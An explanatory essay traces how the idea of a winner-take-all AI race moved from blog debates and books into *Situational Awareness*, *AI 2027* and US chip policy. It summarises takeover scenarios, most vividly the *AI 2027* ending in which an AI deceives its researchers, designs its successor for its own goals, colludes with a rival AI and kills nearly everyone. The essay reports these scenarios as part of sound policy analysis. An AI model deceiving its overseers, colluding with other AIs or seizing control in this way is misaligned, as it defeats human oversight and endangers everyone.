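# How beliefs about winner-take-all AI outcomes spread among investors, policymakers and the public

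## What does it mean to say that AI will be winner-take-all?

A contest is winner-take-all when nearly the whole prize goes to whoever comes first. Many people in technology, finance and government think that AI development is such a contest. They believe the first company or country to build a sufficiently advanced system will gain a lead that nobody can reverse. They usually describe it as a race between the United States and China. The belief matters for policy because it gives those who hold it a reason to hurry and to distrust agreements to go slower.

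Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs. The line between today's systems and AGI is blurry, and the paper notes that a few researchers think AI has already crossed it.

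An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of these ideas, traces the concept to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that this cycle could continue until machines far surpassed people. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible now, since AI coding agents already do a crucial share of AI engineering.

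Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two ways of measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used duration, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic output. In his slow takeoff, the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which is still extremely fast by historical standards. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses "slow" for a takeoff of months to years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Because the labels vary, it is safer to ask how many months a takeoff would last.

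Bostrom also coined the term decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives Bostrom's definition as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for an actor to achieve "complete world domination". That is a very high bar, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a test that is easier to apply. The holder must be able to single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it keeps developing, and it must plausibly have the political will to do so. The condition about political will rules out some weapons for some holders. For example, a terrorist group might release a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity, but no democracy could treat that as an option.

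### Four meanings of "winning"

People who talk about winning the AI race may mean that the winner could dominate its rivals militarily, that its economy would grow further and further ahead of theirs, that one company would control the AI market, or that most of the world would use the winner's technology. Some of these claims require more assumptions than others, and they differ in how permanent the victory would be.

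*The free world must prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that a lead in superintelligence could bring military dominance. Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the US-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own in a 100-hour ground war. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks it would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, by locating submarines with sensors and sabotaging missiles with swarms of tiny drones.

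Mateusz also cites Iraq, but draws the opposite lesson. In Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later Iraq war, the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to install the governments it wanted. Both examples are sound, but they concern different tasks. The 1991 coalition had to defeat an army, whereas "complete world domination" looks more like installing a government, which the United States later failed to do.

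The claim about runaway growth appears in the same chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner writes that once robots and AI can do all labor, growth could reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf the rest. An economy growing 30 percent a year would be nearly fourteen times as large after ten years, compared with about a third larger at 3 percent. But such growth is winner-take-all only if the followers cannot later automate too.

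One meaning of "winner-take-all" is that a company will gain a monopoly in the AI market. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch deck from the AI company Anthropic, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Such a monopolist could be immensely rich and still answer to courts, tax authorities and regulators. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that a company can win even this kind of monopoly, because AI products have few network effects (the advantage a product gains from already having many users) and the leading labs trade places on the leaderboards every month. They concede that there are strong arguments on both sides.

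Officials in the second Trump administration have often used a more modest definition of winning, based on market share. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, as saying that "the metric is market share", referring to chips, models and applications together. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that if American companies have, say, 80 percent of the world market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. Such a win could be undone, because customers can change suppliers. It also doesn't depend on superintelligence. Krishnan has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

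The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 merges these meanings. Its opening, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set standards and gain economic and military benefits. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the result as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The plan compares this contest to the space race, which did have a finish line.

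Several critics reply that the AI race has no finish line. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country with the most advanced models will not necessarily gain a lasting economic or military advantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes a marathon to spread AI through the economy instead of a sprint to AGI. The former officials and analysts who prefer to count several races do not agree on a common course either. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists five races, including a race to the bottom. This criticism is stronger against the market-share version of the race than against Aschenbrenner's. Superintelligence would be the finish line if it brought a decisive advantage, but whether it would is disputed.

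The meaning people have in mind can affect which policies they support. Someone who fears that China will gain a decisive advantage wants to keep advanced chips out of the country, while someone who judges winning by market share may want to sell them there.

### What the strongest claim assumes

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage. This view rests on four premises.

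For AI to be winner-take-all, it must speed up its own development. At some point AI systems would do most or all AI research, and the pace of research would then depend on how good the best systems are at it. The leader would pull away because it has the best systems.

A winner-take-all outcome requires the leader to keep its knowledge from rivals. Knowledge about AI spreads through publications, staff who change employers, espionage, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Sometimes rivals can catch up just by knowing that a method works. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024 with little explanation of how it worked. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could simply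 steal the key algorithms or the finished model.

The leader in AI must turn its lead into usable power before others respond. New weapons have to be tested and manufactured, and troops trained to use them, and a target with surviving nuclear missiles can still retaliate. Rivals may also act early. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the doctrine's own assumptions imply this: if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a state about to lose the race has a strong motive to attack.

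Finally, the winner must control its own AI. Amadori and colleagues find that this premise separates the dominance doctrine from what they call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect equally fast progress but think people will lose control of the resulting AI. Rendall and colleagues argue, in terms drawn from international relations, that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of independent states with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control might take the top position itself.

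The claim fails if any one of the four premises is false. If someone gives each premise a 70 percent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is about 24 percent. But the premises are not independent. A very fast takeoff would leave rivals less time to steal the technology or respond, and leave the winner less time to check its own system.

Believing that AI will be winner-take-all does not commit anyone to racing. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from three others: that American possession of such AI would be good, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing would remain the best policy after rivals reacted. Participants in the debate tend to argue about the last claim and leave the others unstated.

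### Why takeoff speed matters

The advantage a developer gets from a head start depends heavily on the pace of progress. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them t months ahead, and capability doubles every d months. The leader's capability has doubled t/d times since it was where the follower is now, so the leader is 2^(t/d) times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
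|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

A six-month lead is thus a factor of 1.4 if doubling takes a year and a factor of 64 if it takes a month. This is why Aschenbrenner can write that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, and the technology writer Dan Wang can doubt it. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Wang, who says China is behind the United States "but not by years" and expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

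Under this formula, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant as long as the doubling time does, however fast both are moving. The ratio grows only while the leader has sped up and the follower has not. Suppose, for example, that doubling takes a year until a developer automates its research and a month from then on. If the leader automates six months before the follower, its advantage grows from 1.4 to 64 in those six months, then stops growing once the follower automates too. If the leader later reaches a physical limit and slows down again, the follower closes most of the gap within another six months. So even a huge advantage may be temporary, and the leader would have to use it while it lasted, unless it could stop the follower from automating at all.

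It is also unclear which quantity is doubling. The evaluation group METR tracks AI systems' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. Amadori and colleagues (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months. METR put it at about 3.6 months in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." (November 2026). At that pace, a system with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long. But Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) against reading such figures as a measure of intelligence in general, because time horizons could go to infinity without other measures doing so.

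A model that scores 64 times higher on some capability scale does not give its owner 64 times the military power. Christiano made a related point in 2014 in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book. He argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, so they would need a far smaller productivity gain than Christiano's imagined project to match those militaries in size. But they would still have to turn research output into things that can win a war.

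### How to tell whether a belief has spread

Ideas leave traces as they move from one group to another, and some traces are better evidence than others.

Reading or citing a text shows that someone has encountered its ideas, but not that they agree with them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. *AI 2027* itself predicted a race without endorsing one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Public praise, such as Ivanka Trump's for *Situational Awareness*, is somewhat better evidence of agreement, though it doesn't show which of the long essay's claims she accepted.

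Shared wording can help trace how a belief spread if the words are unusual. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the rare phrase "entente strategy" for a plan by which democracies would keep the lead in AI, and he credited the idea to a RAND draft. The word "race" is much weaker evidence, because two speakers may have taken it independently from the Cold War. The House Armed Services Committee was already writing about an "AI race" in 2020, and Mateusz notes that in those years it was often unclear whether people meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. The absence of a term is also weak evidence, since advocates of racing seldom say "decisive strategic advantage" even when they describe one.

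When people change jobs, they can carry ideas with them. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces US limits on selling chips to China back to several officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown research center and a White House office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. A career like this shows that someone had the opportunity to spread ideas in government, but not that they persuaded anyone, because governments also hire people who already agree with them.

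Grants show whose work could expand, but they are poor evidence of what the recipients will conclude. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and the Georgetown center, which Transformer treats as part of the explanation for the Biden administration's thinking. The same foundation, under a new name, is Transformer's own main funder, yet Transformer published a long attack on the race narrative. Investments in chipmakers and power companies don't show whether investors expect a single winner, because they are bets that AI spending will rise, which could happen with one winner or several.

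The reasons people give for a decision are the most direct evidence of their beliefs, but they may have other motives for giving those reasons. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". A stated reason deserves more weight if it predates the decision, if the speaker gave it in private as well as in public, or if the speaker gave something up by acting on it. It must also express a winner-take-all belief. An official who wants to "beat China" may think that the loser could never recover, or may only want American companies to sell more chips.

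## How did the idea travel from internet forums to a wide readership?

The idea that AI could produce a single winner is older than talk of an AI race with China. Its early proponents wrote mostly for one another on blogs, and they expected the winner to be a machine or the small project that built it. About fifteen years later, proponents expected the winner to be a country, and their readers included a vice president.

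I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) without asking who would own the machine. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Good added that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it, a condition people often leave out when they quote him. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In autobiographical notes that the writer James Barrat later published, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing the machines' takeover.

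### One project or many?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on a shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky's employer, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself very quickly. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, followed the debate. He recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that thousands of other people did too.

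Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which would improve its tools in secret, use the better tools to improve them again, and emerge only when it could undercut most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools partly to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing together, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

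Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, since better tools left the team with the same brains. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would also become better at making further improvements. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, he compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a constant investment yields a constant return, the total grows linearly, y = mt. If the returns are reinvested, the growth rate is proportional to the total, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to become explosively more capable. He thought growth at a speed people could follow was unlikely, because it would require the returns to diminish at just the right rate.

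A commenter pointed out that m can take any value. With m at 0.03 a year, the same equation describes an economy growing at about 3 percent. Using the equation to predict whether a takeoff would last a week or a century therefore requires an estimate of m, and Yudkowsky said he did not believe anyone could predict the trajectory quantitatively.

Fast self-improvement would not produce a single winner if rivals could copy or buy the improvements, but Yudkowsky doubted they could. He imagined two AIs that each see an apple and form their own concept of it. They would in effect think in different languages, and if they also had different architectures, translating between them would be harder than learning everything again. An AI with a small head start would therefore keep its gains to itself and build on them.

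Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge, because those who share standards can build on one another's work. He also thought a mind needs a vast stock of content as well as a good architecture, so a loner starting from scratch would rarely beat an established group that had been accumulating content together.

The history of AI since then gives both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. The leading labs use closely related architectures and learn quickly from one another, as Hanson expected. Their models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, which is the kind of content he had in mind, though he also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could be enough. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would arrive as many narrow specialists that could match people only collectively, and today's general-purpose models are closer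 to his view.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about speed. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting about sixty doublings of capability in a week. Yudkowsky answered that it might take years to reach the critical point, and that his argument would still work if the takeoff after that point took two years. Hanson replied that the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but had precedents. The argument depends more on secrecy when the takeoff is longer, which became important when later writers assumed slower takeoffs.

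Hanson also worried about the belief itself. People can frame any big technology as a total war in which they must get it first, share nothing and tolerate no dissent at home. He called total war "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

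Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war" and preferred "winner take all", which he said didn't imply combat. He distinguished three possibilities:

- If progress is smooth enough, nobody takes everything even if nobody shares.
- If it is somewhat steep, one participant can pull ahead of the others when they all hoard their discoveries, but sharing prevents this.
- If it has cliffs, someone will eventually make a discovery that offers the option of taking over the world, however much everyone shared beforehand.

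On this account, a belief in winner-take-all outcomes can be self-fulfilling only when progress is somewhat steep. Yudkowsky counted AI among the cases where progress is extremely steep, but Hanson said he was still waiting for an argument that it belonged there.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, introduced the role of governments to the debate. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a company in private hands once it had a lead in brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Sixteen years later, Aschenbrenner made much the same prediction about AGI.

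### Bostrom turns it into a question of power

Nick Bostrom had already coined the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the word to define a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give somebody the option of becoming a singleton. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed a fuller argument about this possibility and the decisive strategic advantage it would require.

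The book compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In past contests over strategic technologies, the runner-up usually trailed by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could have either result.

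Bostrom then asked whether the holder of a decisive advantage would use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. He argued that a superintelligence with a comparable lead might have fewer reasons for restraint. For example, it could be surer of success and would not have to hold together a government whose members disagreed. His argument about what the winner would do was therefore partly about an AI acting on its own goals, and it applies less well to a president using a powerful AI as a tool.

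Bostrom expected competition to push projects to cut safety work. He did not recommend racing, and wanted AI developers to collaborate and share the benefits widely. In a model he had published with Stuart Armstrong and Shulman in 2013, teams could become more reckless when they knew how well their rivals were doing.

The book took the idea well beyond the blogs. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the academic journal *Futures*, calling it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature and a must-read for people interested in the long-term future.

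### Could a slow takeoff still have a winner?

Many people who took up Bostrom's question came to doubt that a takeoff would last only days. Kaj Sotala, who had summarized the 2008 debate for the published collection, had already distinguished decisive advantage from fast takeoff in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (2016).

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slower takeoff in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). He wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, and the first project to reach AGI would have a modest lead over many rivals with slightly worse AI. People who expect a fast takeoff think the same project would emerge into a world much like that of 2018.

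One argument for fast takeoff was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build technological civilizations. A small improvement might therefore bring a sudden leap. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so easy gains remained when that ability began to matter. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they have probably collected such gains along the way.

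Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one, can include very abrupt change. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute for human labor and AI output triples every year. With human output set at 1, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 0.01 to 1, which almost doubled the total, and a little ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. This takeoff just qualifies as slow, although AI output has gone from about 1 percent of human output to 300 percent in five years. If AI output more than tripled each year, the takeoff would count as fast. The commenter had once given fast takeoff a 30 percent chance but had since raised that to between 40 and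 50 percent.

In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, argued that even if AI takeoff were slow, it could still produce a decisive advantage. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are common in technology. Spying and leaks would not speed up tenfold along with everything else, so a company that hoarded its discoveries might keep its lead long enough to gain a decisive advantage.

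Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which he had posted by January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A company that has hoarded 100 ideas is two years ahead if the rest of the world discovers 50 a year, but only ten weeks ahead if the world speeds up to 500 a year. Kokotajlo compared the leader and its rival to two cars on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind, representing discoveries that everyone can use, pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 percent of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

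The correction still allowed for a company or a country to gain a decisive advantage. A company might do so much of the important research itself that research done elsewhere hardly mattered. Kokotajlo thought 30 percent of the world's total would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff that lasted several years. Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, had doubts about companies, but to Kokotajlo's surprise he thought a major power might well pull ahead and become able to win a war easily. So by 2021 both thought a country might win, even though they disagreed about takeoff, and this was the version of the idea that reached Washington.

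### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on its own website in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. It makes a five-step argument in about 165 pages, addressed as much to people in government as to AI researchers.

The first is a set of trend lines. Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding roughly another threefold. Together they multiply what he calls effective compute by about ten each year. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", or changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving a chatbot tools and time to reason. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he wrote, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He forecast that another jump of that size would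 produce a system that could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. That forecast relies on both the growth in compute, which can be measured, and the comparison with students, which is an analogy.

In the next step of Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI automates AI research. He imagined the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night and making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He concluded that obstacles such as limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow the explosion but not prevent it. This step also offers an answer to Hanson, because the big community that supplies thousands of small insights could now exist inside one company.

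The third step is the military dominance that the previous section described. The fourth is that China could still compete despite American export controls. Aschenbrenner argued that China could build power plants quickly enough to supply enormous data centers, and could steal the algorithms it lacked. He thought a close race would be especially dangerous, because neither side could stop to make its systems safe without risking falling behind. With a comfortable lead, the United States could use some months of that lead to work on safety. He therefore wanted the labs to tighten their security at once.

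As the last step, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through close partnerships with the labs and without formally nationalizing them. Once its lead was secure, the United States could offer other countries, including China, a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting rules.

Most of these parts came from the forums. Aschenbrenner quoted Good's passage at the start of his chapter on the intelligence explosion. His emphasis on hoarding discoveries resembles Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, and Shulman had predicted government control in 2008. Kokotajlo's correction was that a lead shrinks when general progress speeds up, unless the leader makes most of that progress itself and keeps it secret. Aschenbrenner's scenario meets both conditions if the United States automates research first and the labs fix their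 security. If they don't, his argument implies a close race.

Aschenbrenner's essay dropped or weakened some of the earlier writers' cautions. Yudkowsky expected that the winner, by default, would be an AI that nobody controlled. Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to this danger and admitted that things could go badly wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion, but he thought researchers could probably solve the problem, and his strategy depends on their success. He also put off cooperation until after victory, whereas Bostrom had treated competition as a reason to collaborate from the start. Because the essay urges one government to act before the other does, it leaves little room for Hanson's warning that a race can begin because people believe in it.

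The vocabulary changed as well. Mateusz points out that Aschenbrenner wrote about a "decisive economic and military advantage", whereas Bostrom had written about world domination. Officials already talk about military and economic advantage, so the new wording probably made the idea easier to accept.

Mateusz dates the rise of the race argument to 2024 and names Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as the two documents that did most to spread it. That November a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by then Aschenbrenner was running an investment fund based on his forecasts. The timing alone doesn't show that *Situational Awareness* caused the commission's proposal. American executives had been citing China as a reason to move fast since at least 2021, when Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said that China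 was not "stopping things because of regulation". Aschenbrenner added a reason to think that whoever came second might never catch up.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and resigned in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It tells the story of the next few years month by month.

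"AI 2027" extrapolates trends in compute and AI capability. It was written one period at a time, with each step based on what would plausibly happen next, and early drafts were scrapped and restarted. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. This method is good at exposing steps that don't fit together, but it can't make a long chain of events likely, because each added detail could turn out differently.

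In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. China concentrates its researchers and chips in one national effort but remains behind, and early in 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. After the theft, the Americans tighten security, the White House becomes more involved, and China's progress becomes an argument against every delay. By the autumn, OpenBrain's newest system is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week, and researchers find evidence that it is deceiving them. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it, with China about two months behind.

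In one ending the committee continues. The AI designs its successor to serve its own goals and gains the trust of the government and the military. It then strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also out of human control, and the arms race appears to end in a treaty. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the committee slows down. OpenBrain shuts off the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can more easily read. The slowdown succeeds partly because the US government pools the computing power of several American companies, which lets OpenBrain keep its lead. Humanity survives, and a small committee holds extraordinary power. The authors said they were not recommending this course. They had first written the disastrous ending, which they found more plausible, and then looked for a more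 hopeful alternative.

Both endings of *AI 2027* accept much of the winner-take-all belief. In both, superintelligence settles who controls the future, and a lead of a few months has enormous value. Unlike in *Situational Awareness*, the AIs win a close race, so the rivalry with China is mainly the reason people give for ignoring evidence that they are losing control of the AIs.

Vice President Vance, a reader of *AI 2027*, discussed AI with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. In the scenario's ending where nearly everyone dies, the committee reasons in much the same way when it decides to continue.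 A reader can evidently come away from *AI 2027* more worried about a rival than about the race itself. But Vance might have held that view before reading it, since it was already common in Washington.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their forecasts. When the scenario came out, his median for AGI was 2028 and some of his colleagues expected it later, so the year in the title was never their shared central estimate. By November 2025 he was saying around 2030. He gave that forecast a year before METR reported the faster doubling of time horizons described in the previous section, so it is a poor guide to what the evidence of late 2026 suggests.

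Kokotajlo had begun by asking how a project might gain a decisive advantage by hoarding its research. He and his co-authors later wrote *AI 2040*, a policy plan for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. In its scenario, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels compelled to race.

### Objections from the same community

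Many of the sharpest critics of the race narrative share its assumptions about how powerful AI could become. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI risk, responded to the congressional commission in November 2024 with "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race". As Mateusz summarizes it, Lovely showed that the commission had cited no evidence that China's government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz found that the government was mostly interested in particular applications of AI, and warned that an American crash program could start the race it was meant to win.

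This is the objection Hanson made in 2008, now applied to two governments, and it has the same weakness. Advocates of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, in which case American restraint gains nothing and talk of a race does little extra harm. The objection is strong only if China's choices depend on America's, and a lack of evidence in one American report can't establish that they do.

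The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, argued that it hardly matters who is ahead in the contest to build superintelligence. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark expects both sides to lose massively if either one builds superintelligence, so he called the contest a "suicide race". His conclusion requires a high probability that people could not control the result, and *Situational Awareness* gives a more optimistic view of control.

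In early 2025, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, objected to the national-security framing. They drew on securitization theory, which holds that a problem becomes a security threat partly because influential people succeed in describing it as one. They accepted that some AI capabilities are security threats, but argued that treating all progress toward superintelligence as a threat makes every advance by a rival look like an attack and draws attention away from more specific dangers. Their example was the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model that January, when commentators focused on the company being Chinese and said much less about whether the weights of very capable models should be released for anyone to download.

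Other critics doubted that AI would give any country a decisive advantage. In a podcast summary on the same forum, Rodriguez reports two guests' view that AI is unlikely to make any country confident enough to launch a nuclear first strike. A government cannot rehearse the attack on the real target, and even a strike that was 95 percent effective would leave some of the enemy's weapons intact. Mateusz suggests that if two countries raced for a decisive advantage that neither could reach, they might acquire far more destructive militaries and settle into a standoff like the Cold War, with AI adding new ways for a crisis to escalate.

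## How did the belief enter United States policy?

American policy drew on two beliefs. The belief that China was a serious rival in AI spread through Washington from 2017. Several years later, officials also encountered the belief that the first country to build AGI might keep its lead for good. Joe Biden's administration linked the two. The link weakened in Donald Trump's second term, when several of his officials kept talking about a race but doubted that AGI was near.

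### Reactions to China's 2017 plan

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the plan aimed to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition, make China the world's "primary" leader in AI, and build an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. These are goals for leadership and growth, and they don't imply that whoever came second would stay second.

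The plan also listed a shortage of "high-end chips" as one reason China lagged. The 2018 paper predicted that machine learning would become a flashpoint in the wider competition between the United States and China over semiconductors. An outside analyst could thus foresee the target of the later American controls more than four years in advance, without mentioning AGI.

American defense companies and think tanks reacted quickly. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the Pentagon consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. The article placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. By 2018 such language was common enough that *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned it could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners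 on safety. The paper accepted that the language partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's new goals.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, told Congress in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commission wanted more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. All of these proposals make sense even if AI is simply an important military and commercial technology. Congress and the Pentagon followed them only in part. The Pentagon's request for AI money slightly more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

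### The October 2022 export controls

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to build supercomputers. The most detailed account of the decision is a history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that interviewed many of the officials involved.

In Carnegie's account, Biden's advisers believed that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were close to breakthroughs that would bring "disproportionate gains to nations that acquired them first", and that losing this competition would be disastrous. This belief comes close to winner-take-all, but it covered three technologies, not only AI, and a country can gain a great deal from being first without keeping the advantage forever.

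The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president, assumed that AI capability would grow exponentially with computing power over time, so a small restriction on chips early on would have large effects later. For example, if two countries start with equal computing power, and one country's triples every year while the other's only doubles, the first will have nearly eight times as much after five years. This gave them a reason to act at once, before the gap in chips could close.

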